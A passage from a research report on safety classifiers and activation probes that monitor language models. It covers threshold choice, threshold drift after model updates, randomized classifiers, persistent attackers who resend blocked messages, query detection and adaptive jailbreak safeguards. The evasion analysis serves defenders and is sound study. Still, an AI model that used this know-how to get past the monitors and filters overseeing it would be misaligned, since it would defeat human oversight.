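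In the most recent comparison, Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris against seven other open models in November 2026. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items. They also measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at each model's default threshold or from its written verdict. On user requests, Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 (88.8% and 88.5%), but at the 5% limit Iris flagged 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek flagged 46.6%. On responses, GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 but flagged only 48.3% of harmful responses at the limit, while Iris flagged 93.2%.

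Ovalle and colleagues attribute these drops to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 or 1. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the models also differ in size, training and much else. It also favors Iris, because its developers trained it on the same safety policy they used to label the test. Even so, current models can evidently look equally good at their default thresholds but differ by 32 points under a false-positive limit.

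### Where the default threshold falls

The opposite problem is a default threshold so high that the classifier hardly flags anything. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and varied the threshold for three of the classifiers. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose above that. The threshold made almost no difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general model, which flagged too much at every setting.

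ShieldGemma 2B, a smaller version of ShieldGemma, missed most harmful prompts at the default threshold of 0.5. The benchmark's general section has 349 harmful and 251 harmless prompts in each language. Based on the published F1 and false-positive rate, the classifier caught about 105 of the harmful prompts in English but only about 15 in Burmese, where it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt. It ranked the Burmese prompts much better than chance, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in Burmese, but its ranking was no better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped.

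These results don't justify a threshold of 0.1 in deployment. More than half of the prompts in that section are harmful, which makes false alarms look unimportant. At its default threshold, Llama Guard 3 8B already flagged 12% of the harmless prompts on average, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 could only raise that figure. An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts would have to raise the threshold instead.

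Tasawong and colleagues also looked at prompts and responses that human annotators had labeled "sensitive", often because they couldn't agree whether the text was safe. The three classifiers frequently gave these items scores near 0 or 1. A system that sends only items with middling scores to a second check would therefore miss many of those that most need one.

Some commercial filters limit the operator's choice of threshold even more. Google's Model Armor gives only four levels of risk, Lakera Guard five and Azure AI Content Safety eight. Four levels allow just three thresholds, apart from flagging everything or nothing.

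### A jump that came from the evaluation code

Coarse scores can also mislead the people measuring a classifier. The interpolation error that Xiao found turned a false-positive rate of 1.5% into 50%. The classifier used one measure of text similarity and had only two possible scores. It flagged 1.5% of harmless messages with the threshold at the high score and all of them with the threshold at the low score. The requested threshold of 0.5 lay roughly halfway between the two scores, so the software reported a rate roughly halfway between 1.5% and 100%, which no threshold would have produced.

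Counting flagged messages directly changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 published versions. The errors could be small where a version produced many distinct scores. For a version that combined three measures of similarity, the software reported 2.2% and the true rate was 1.9%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.998, because AUROC measures ranking, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The one-measure version raised slightly fewer false alarms than the three-measure version, 23 compared with 29 among the same 1,500 messages, although its published false-positive rate was about 23 times as high.

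## Experiments on thresholds kept after a model update

A threshold that gives the right false-positive rate can give a very different one after the operator updates the AI model. Probes are especially vulnerable because their scores depend on the internal workings of the model they monitor, so an update can change those scores even if the probe stays the same.

### What a probe reads

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) notes that training a probe takes only a few hundred labeled examples.

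Training fits a probe's weights to one model's activations, and another model may arrange the same information differently. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models were trained separately but have activation vectors of the same length, and the moved probes did no better than chance.

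Much more carries over to an updated model, because it usually starts from the old one. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them unchanged to later versions trained for chat or reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A probe can still rank prompts correctly even when all its scores move. If an update shifts the activations along the direction the probe measures, every score rises or falls. A shift at right angles to that direction does not change the scores.

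### A uniform shift

Take the earlier example with normally distributed scores, where a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages. An update then changes every score by the same amount:

| Change in every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.92 |
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same because the messages keep their order. An operator who checked only the AUROC would not notice that false alarms had more than tripled or that recall had fallen by almost half.

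A new threshold fixes a uniform shift, but it can't restore information that the probe has lost. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated both problems. A large uniform shift cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss in accuracy.

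Real updates can weaken the signal too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes on updated versions of two public models, in 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. Duan also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, but not the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

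### Tests on 16 public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how probes perform when they and their thresholds are kept after a model update. They studied 16 updates to public models and tested two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 test cells. In each cell, they trained probes on the older model and set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the test prompts through the newer model without changing the probe or the threshold. To reduce the influence of chance, they trained five probes per cell and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

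In the first phase of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cells. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that case, and it did not change by more than that in any of the 18 cells.

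Some of the results were:

| Phase | Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
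| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| 2 | Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, both chat | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| 2 | Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over the random splits, which is why Mistral's is 17.4 rather than 15.)

In all ten cells where false positives at least doubled, recall also rose, so the probes missed fewer harmful prompts but flagged far more harmless ones than the operator intended. In the later Mistral update, scores fell instead, and the probe missed most of the harmful prompts at the old threshold.

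The count of ten depends on the cutoffs of doubling and halving, which Shire and Kim chose after seeing the first scores. In four of the ten cells, the range across random splits includes ratios below 2. The larger changes don't depend on this choice. For the biggest Mistral rise, the ratio ranges from 10 to 33 across splits.

The update also made the probe flag more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer of Mistral 7B, the share of XSTest's safe prompts it flagged rose from 5.3% on the base model to 48% on the chat model. Tsatsos found a similar problem with probes left at their default threshold. They flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on versions trained to reason.

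With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells. The normal-distribution example shows the same tendency, since a given shift multiplies a low rate by more than a high one. But in five of the cells where the rate no longer doubled, it still rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, down from just above 2 or 3, so the looser limit reduced the problem without removing it.

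### Why the two phases can't be compared

The difference between 8 of 9 cells in one phase and 3 of 9 in the other can't show that turning a base model into a chat model is the dangerous step, because several other things changed between the phases.

Every first-phase update started from a base model, and Shire and Kim gave the models plain text both before and after the update. Most second-phase updates started from a chat model, and the chat models received prompts in their usual conversation format. The probes in the two phases also averaged activations over different parts of the input. The second phase used more harmless prompts to set the threshold. A rule written in advance determined which updates to include in the second phase, but no record of such a rule survives for the first.

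The prompt format could have a large effect. In three second-phase updates, the text given to the model changed along with its weights, and both cells where false positives doubled came from these updates. When Shire and Kim instead read the activations at the end of the formatted prompt, false positives didn't double in either cell, and in one they fell by more than half. That test also used newly selected layers and probe settings, so it doesn't isolate the cause either.

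A more controlled experiment suggests that the kind of training does matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate differed from its target by an average factor of about 1.6 across layers with the general data and about 10 with the safety data. Further training didn't make the error larger. They ran each kind of training once, on one model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

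### Explaining the change from the mean and spread

A uniform shift explains only part of what happened, because updates also spread the scores out or squeeze them together. Shire and Kim therefore used a model with two quantities, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model turns an old score s into

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

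and counts how many of the resulting scores reach the old threshold. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, a threshold of 2.33 is only 1.46 standard deviations above the new mean. With normally distributed scores, the false-positive rate would be 7.2%, about twice what the shift alone would produce.

In the second phase, Shire and Kim tested the two-number model on 63 combinations of update and layer. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate for 90.5% of them, compared with 73% for a model that used only the mean. Many of the rates had barely changed, which made a close match easy. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-number model was close in 17 and the mean-only model in 9.

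This model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. For a practical check, Shire and Kim took the mean and standard deviation from a separate set of stored harmless prompts. They then estimated the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one as

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels, only the stored prompts and access to the updated model.

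They compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. A combination counted as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The AUROC rule, which they built from two of Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations passed |
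|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

A stricter AUROC rule would probably not help much, since falls in AUROC were only weakly related to changes in the false-positive rate. The general test caught more damage but flagged nearly half of the undamaged combinations. Counting the stored prompts that reached the old threshold worked about as well as the formula, so most operators could start with that count.

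All of these checks can miss a loss of recall that affects only one kind of harm. Shire and Kim altered some updates to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, recall fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimate. A check on labeled harmful prompts from each category caught all three of these runs, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the results.

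### Resetting the threshold

If the check finds a problem, the operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine first-phase cells, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because the old scores can't be used to set the new threshold. The prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic the operator chose the limit for.

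Individual resets can vary a lot around that average. According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), an operator needs roughly 4/(r²p) harmless examples to measure a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 examples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. With only 1,000 examples, a single reset aimed at 1% could easily give 0.5% or 1.5%.

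Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old recall. In the largest Mistral case, recall had risen from 40% to 79% only because the probe was flagging many more inputs. After the reset, recall was 35%.

The stored prompts also need protection. If an attacker replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold might catch less than 2% of harmful prompts.

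Another repair is to convert the new model's activations back into the old model's arrangement, so that the old probe works on them. Duan found that this restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, counting it as restored if it recovered at least half of the loss or rose back above 0.70. The repair was much less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the conversion in 27 tests each. The rate was still more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 with the other. An operator who uses this repair therefore still has to check the threshold.

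Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes recalibrating the whole range of scores at every release. On Berlin's scale, a threshold of 0.3 always gives a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 gives 0.1%, and 0.7 gives 0.01%. Teams that use the scores can then keep their thresholds from one release to the next. On card-fraud data, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% for the 0.01% target. This test used one fraud detector and one split of the data. It shows that the calibration can be accurate, but it didn't check whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate after a model update.

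### Other evidence on drifting thresholds

A change in the prompts can have much the same effect as a change in the model. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested new kinds of prompts while keeping the model and its method of scoring harmfulness fixed. On paraphrased prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858, and F1 at the old threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.734. Choosing a new threshold raised F1 only to 0.769. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes attempts to get around safeguards, a new threshold raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.664. The old threshold therefore caused part of the drop in F1, but the scores also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less well.

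Different reference prompts can change recall even more. On WildJailbreak, a threshold based on the original harmless prompts caught 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for the best threshold on the new data. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. In these cases, the operator needs fresh examples because rerunning the old ones would not reveal the change.

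Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study from October 2026 that tracked thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate through successive stages of training. It again found that rankings stayed stable while thresholds drifted. Thresholds moved more after updates to base models than after updates to models already trained for chat, which fits the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases.

A different kind of probe may reduce the drift. Bakker and Louizos describe each message by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference examples. The updated model processes those examples too, so their activations change along with the message's. These probes lost less performance after updates than ordinary ones, but this was measured with AUROC, which doesn't show whether an old threshold would keep its false-positive rate.

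### What this implies for commercial systems

These experiments show that an ordinary model update can multiply a probe's false alarms or halve its recall while AUROC barely changes, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Shire and Kim used models with at most 9 billion parameters, trained the probes themselves, and assumed that the operator would keep the old threshold. A company such as Google, which uses probes with Gemini, controls both the model and the probe, so it can retrain or retest the probe before releasing an update.

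Developers who rely on another company's classifier have less control. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its content classifier, suggests using the scores for each category of harm to route messages or send them to human reviewers. In a copy of the guide on another website, OpenAI warns that custom rules based on these scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the model. Developers don't need access to activations to check for such a change. They can rerun a stored set of harmless messages and count how many reach their threshold.

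## Experiments on randomized and changing classifiers

The updates in those experiments changed a classifier's decisions by accident, but an operator can also vary a classifier on purpose so that attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier attempts. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 2006 proposal to place a classifier's boundary at random. Since then, researchers have tested the idea on spam, malware and images.

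### Four designs

| Design | When the system makes the draw | What repeating the same message reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random threshold | For each request, account or period | With a new draw each time, how far the score is from the range where messages always pass |
| Noise in the score or the input | Usually for each request | With enough repeats, roughly how close the message is to passing |
| Random choice among classifiers | Usually for each request | Whether any classifier in the pool passes the message |
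| Scheduled replacement | Once per period | Nothing new until the next replacement |

Noise in the score has the same effect as a random threshold, since raising a score is equivalent to lowering the threshold by the same amount. Noise in the input is different, because it can change one message's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

How well a random threshold works depends heavily on when the system draws it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a message scores 0.59. The system then flags it 95% of the time. If each request gets a new threshold, an attacker who sends the message 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. If each account keeps one threshold, repeated attempts from the same account all get the same result, but an attacker with 20 accounts again has a 64% chance. If the system draws one threshold a day,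 the attacker has to wait for a day when the threshold is above 0.59, but the message then gets through from every account.

Randomness can also give attackers information they couldn't get from a fixed threshold. Messages scoring 0.55 and 0.59 both fail every time when the threshold is fixed at 0.5. With the random threshold, the first passes 25% of the time and the second 5%, so an attacker who counts the results can tell which is closer to passing.

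### Early tests on spam and malware

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tested random choice among classifiers on 2,000 emails, half of them spam. They reduced each email to 20 numbers and trained an ordinary filter on all 20. They also trained two smaller filters on 10 numbers each, picked at random, and switched randomly between them. A simulated spammer then altered the data to do the most damage to each design, with a penalty for large changes.

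| | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, all 20 numbers | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two filters, alternating at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The randomized design lowered accuracy by about two points in normal use and raised it by about 21 under attack. But Colbaugh and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it doesn't separate the effect of alternating from that of using two different filters. A system that always averaged the two might have done as well. The attack also shifted the 20 numbers directly, so the result might not match any email a spammer could write.

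Results for randomized support vector machines were less encouraging. These are linear classifiers with noise in their weights, spread as widely as possible without losing much accuracy. According to Miller and colleagues, attackers who first learned the classifier by querying it still evaded it 65% of the time on some data, compared with 80% for the fixed version. They point out that a randomized classifier must give mostly correct answers to be useful, and an attacker can train a good imitation on those answers.

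*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that small random changes to a neural network's weights made it up to 74.2% more resilient to attack. It also finds that every defense fails if the attacker may alter the input enough.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) studied a game in which the defender chooses a probability distribution over classifier weights, the attacker chooses one over changes to the attack messages, and each tries to minimize its own expected loss. They trained a classifier on the game's equilibrium and compared it with a standard support vector machine and two non-random classifiers designed to resist attack. They tested the classifiers on email from 2007 and a collection of malicious and harmless PDF files, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%.

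As the attacks grew stronger, the randomized classifier kept a higher recall than the standard one. So did one of the non-random classifiers, which was designed for attackers who can change a set number of features. Rota Bulò and colleagues explain that both classifiers spread their weights more evenly, so a spammer had to change more words to lower the score. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the improvement. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how much the probability distributions contributed.

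Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, built a larger system for detecting malware. They selected a pool of classifiers from decision trees, neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, along with versions hardened against attack. For each file, the system picks one classifier from the pool at random, with preset odds. At the highest threat level, the best configurations reached 52.6% accuracy on Android apps and 100% on Windows files. The Windows attacks were weaker because the attacker could only add features to a file, not remove them.

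Randomness probably wasn't the main reason for these results. The researchers compared three ways of setting the odds of picking each classifier: equal odds, a game-theoretic calculation and a ranking of the classifiers. Against the strong attacker, the game-theoretic odds used at most 30% of the pool, and in some conditions they always picked the same classifier. They still did slightly better than the ranking, which always mixed several. The weakest Windows configuration, at about 80% accuracy, used equal odds. Pools chosen for variety did better than pools of the individually best classifiers, because an attack that fooled one member was less likely to fool the others.

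The attackers in the main tests knew the training data and the features, but not which classifiers were in the pool. They built attacks against their own substitute classifiers, hoping the attacks would also work on StratDef. The results therefore don't show how the system would do against an attacker who knew which classifiers were in the pool and how likely each was to be chosen.

### Attackers who notice the randomness

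Sethi and colleagues simulated an attacker who learns to allow for random answers. Their classifier consisted of 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features. Normally the majority decides. In the randomized version, the share of votes for "legitimate" becomes the chance of passing, so an input with 40 of 50 votes passes 80% of the time. This is equivalent to drawing a new threshold on the vote share for every request.

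The attacker first sends probes, then builds attacks that resemble the probes that passed. On five datasets, including phishing pages and recordings of mouse movements by people and bots, randomization reduced the attack success rate by an average of 22.9%.

The more careful attacker sends each probe five times and keeps only those that pass every time. A probe with a 50% chance of passing survives this filter 3% of the time, while one with a 95% chance survives 77% of the time. The remaining inputs are mostly ones that the classifier reliably accepts. The attack success rate rose again by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of its average level against the ordinary majority vote, so randomization mainly made the attacker send five times as many probes.

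These attackers would accept any input that passed, but someone seeking help with a particular crime needs a specific kind of request to pass. This difference could change which design is best. Sethi and colleagues cite a proof that choosing among the classifiers with equal probability is best against attackers with a specific target, while using no randomization is best against attackers who will use anything that works.

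### The repeated-attempt objection

A more basic objection concerns attackers who learn nothing at all and just try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the system catches each attempt with probability q and makes a new, independent draw each time, the chance that it catches all N attempts is

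qᴺ

At q = 90% and N = 20, this is 12%, so 88% of attackers get through at least once. The chance of at least one success rises as follows:

| Chance of catching each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Resending an attack that a deterministic classifier has blocked doesn't help, even if the classifier misses 10% of attacks overall. But if a randomized classifier catches each attempt independently with 90% probability, an attacker can resend a blocked attack until it gets through. Randomizing can therefore leave recall on single attempts unchanged while making the system much weaker against persistent attackers.

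The formula applies to each message separately, so q can't simply be the classifier's overall recall. If the system always flags the same nine attacks in ten and always passes the tenth, its recall is 90%, but resending an attack never changes the result. The objection applies to messages whose outcome depends on the random draw. If the threshold is drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, a message scoring 0.7 is flagged every time, while one scoring 0.59 eventually passes. Given enough attempts, the random threshold is hardly better than a fixed one at 0.6, even though its average is 0.5.

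A random pool of classifiers has the same weakness, because a persistent attacker needs to fool only one member and wait for the system to pick it. The operator could instead run every classifier on every message and flag any message that at least one of them flags, but the false alarms add up. When Rashid and Such tried this rule, the false-positive rate reached 25% on Android apps.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense for image classifiers. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. For the deterministic version, they used the same noise patterns every time. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used the results to calculate how well both versions would resist repeated attempts. The randomized version did worse for every number of copies they tried,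 including the 100 in the original design.

### Removing the randomness from existing defenses

Randomness might still help if it made each attempt much harder. To test this, Lucas and colleagues compared three published randomized defenses with deterministic versions of the same defenses. The attacker could see inside the classifier and searched for the most damaging small change to each picture. The researchers measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still labeled correctly under attack.

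Randomized smoothing performed about equally well with fixed and random noise once the vote included around five noisy copies of the picture. The second defense, which adds noise to a picture and then adjusts it to look more like the training data, also performed almost the same with either kind of noise.

The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates pictures by turning noise into an image. Fixing the noise reduced its robust accuracy considerably:

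| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| New random noise every time | 88% |

Rotating among three noise patterns worked as well as fully random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the deterministic noise removal provides most of the protection, because the fixed version keeps 76% of the original's robustness. That is reasonable, but the 21-point difference is large. Varying the noise may make successful attacks rarer, or it may only disrupt this attack's step-by-step search, in which case a better search would remove some of the benefit. Attackers beat an earlier defense, which randomly altered pictures, by including the same random alterations in their search.

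Even if the 21-point advantage is real, it may disappear after many retries. If every picture had the same 88% chance of a correct label, 60% would be labeled correctly on all four of four attempts, below the fixed version's 67%. The chance actually differs between pictures, so the decline would be slower.

Deterministic defenses are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues tested one by searching a grid of points around each picture, in a few chosen directions. The search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while one run of a standard attack found only 63%, which would have made the defense look much stronger than it was. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic version alongside any randomized defense.

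### Ways to limit repeated attempts

The nag factor requires a new random draw for each attempt, and Lucas and colleagues assume that each attempt takes few resources and carries no risk. An operator can change all three conditions.

The simplest change is to give a message the same draw every time, for example by computing the draw from the message and a secret key. An attacker who resends the message then always gets the same answer. Changing one word would still produce a new draw, so the system also has to recognize near-copies. Using one draw per account avoids this problem, but the attacker can then search for that account's threshold as they would for any hidden threshold, or open more accounts.

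Penalties for failed attempts also help, as they do in the game theory of random thresholds. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being caught, an attacker who loses the account at the first flag succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who loses it at the third flag succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 88% for 20 attempts without penalty. Limiting attempts works similarly, with a 19% chance of success for two attempts and 41% for five. Both measures are less effective when attackers can easily get another account.

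False alarms build up over a harmless user's messages, as they do over repeated checks on one conversation. If each message independently had a 1% chance of a false flag, 18% of harmless users would get at least one flag in 20 messages, so closing accounts at the first flag would be far too harsh. Closing them at the third flag would affect only about 0.1% of harmless users over 20 messages but about 32% over 200, so flags would have to expire, or a reviewer would have to look at the account before it closed.

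### Detecting an attacker's queries

An operator can also look for signs that attackers are probing the classifier. Many attackers first query a classifier to train an imitation of it, then develop an attack against the imitation. To train it efficiently, they need queries close to the classifier's boundary, and those tend to look unusual.

Miller and colleagues describe a detector for such queries that uses a neural network's internal activations. It learns which activations are typical of each class, then looks for inputs whose activations are unusual for the predicted class and too typical of another. On handwritten digits, it separated an attacker's queries from ordinary pictures with an AUROC of at least 0.97, before the attacker had an accurate imitation of the network. Random queries are even easier to detect because they don't look like any digit. Miller and colleagues argue that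 spreading queries over many bots wouldn't hide them, since each query looks unusual on its own.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can still miss many attack queries when its false-positive rate must be very low. If its scores for attack and ordinary queries were normally distributed with equal spreads, it would catch about 63% of attack queries at a 1% false-positive rate and 33% at 0.1%. That may be enough to expose a search involving hundreds of queries, although heavy users would also set off more false alarms. It is less clear how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it and chose more ordinary-looking queries, because the attack in this test came from earlier work and was not designed to avoid it.

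Detecting a search is probably harder with text than with digits. A student whose chemistry question gets blocked may reword it several times, and so may an attacker. Their messages could look very similar, so an operator would need evidence about the purpose of the requests as well as their pattern.

### Replacing or updating the classifier

Replacing a classifier on a schedule limits how long an attacker can use a message that gets past it. If finding such a message takes an hour and the operator changes the classifier once a day, the message works for the other 23 hours. Changing the classifier every two hours would cut that to one hour. This assumes that the new classifier catches the message, which it may not if it was trained on data similar to the old one's.

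Sethi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that passes anything with at least one of two signs of legitimacy. If attackers imitate only the first sign, the operator can start requiring the second. If they imitate both, no retraining on those two signs can separate their messages from legitimate ones. The researchers therefore suggest keeping some informative features out of the deployed classifier. Attackers can't learn by probing that these features matter, so the operator can use them later to recognize attacks and build a replacement.

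Work on language models has concentrated on safeguards that learn from new attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), separates static designs from dynamic ones that adapt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a dynamic safeguard that treats unfamiliar inputs as possible new attacks and trains on them after deployment. It was designed this way because existing classifiers do badly on new kinds of jailbreak. Llama Guard's success rate, for example, fell as low as 12% on kinds missing from its training data.

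AdaptiveGuard recognized 96% of the unfamiliar attacks. After a median of two updates, it stopped all of them, twice as fast as Llama Guard with the same kind of updating. It also lost less performance on familiar data, with an F1 of 85% after learning the new attacks, compared with 80% for Llama Guard.

The researchers compiled the attack dataset from ten existing jailbreak methods. Such a test measures how quickly a safeguard learns a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker would respond to each update with a new attack, and the two updates might then have to start over.

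*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes updating a list of safety rules instead of retraining the language model. The list starts empty, and the system adds rules as it observes jailbreak attempts, but it has no rule for the first attack of a new kind.

Results against fixed attacks have been a poor guide to how well safeguards hold up against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and planted instructions, using well-resourced attackers who adapted to each defense, and found that none was robust. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

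More recent studies test defenses against adaptive attackers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an attacker that reads each reply and revises its next prompt, because a fixed set of prompts doesn't adjust to the defense. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the attackers know which defense they face, except for one defense that was too expensive to test this way. Both studies test layered safeguards, not random or regularly changing ones. To test a changing safeguard as rigorously, researchers would have to let the attacker start a new search after every update and measure how long each version lasts.

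## How people respond to published thresholds in welfare and finance

Most of the attackers in these experiments were computer programs. Governments have published cutoffs for benefits, taxes and cash reports for decades, and their records show how people respond when they know exactly where a threshold is. If many people adjust to it, the records show bunching, which means there are more cases just on the favorable side of the cutoff than a smooth distribution would have.

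### Measuring the excess

Researchers have to estimate the smooth distribution, because nobody can observe what people would have done without the cutoff. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, applies a standard method to cryptocurrency exchanges, some of which had to check the identity of customers who traded $1,000 or more. The method sorts trades between $750 and $1,250 into bins $10 wide and fits a smooth curve (a third-degree polynomial) to the number of trades in each. The fit leaves out the $100 just below the threshold, so that bunching there can't distort the curve. If Cⱼ is the actual number of trades in bin j and Ĉⱼ is the number the curve predicts, the excess over the ten omitted bins is

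B = Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)

and the bunching estimate b is B divided by the average Ĉⱼ. Suppose the curve predicts 200 trades in each of the ten bins, or 2,000 in total, and the exchange recorded 2,600. Then B is 600 and b is 3. The excess is as large as three ordinary bins, which is 30% more trades than expected over the whole $100. To judge whether chance could explain the excess, Nershi resamples the curve's errors 1,000 times and measures how much b varies.

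An excess can have other causes. People like round numbers, so someone may deposit $1,000 and trade $995 after fees. Another rule may use the same cutoff. The records may also start to cover different people, for example if an agency begins interviewing in poorer neighborhoods. Researchers check whether the same pattern appears at other round numbers, in places without the rule, or before the rule began.

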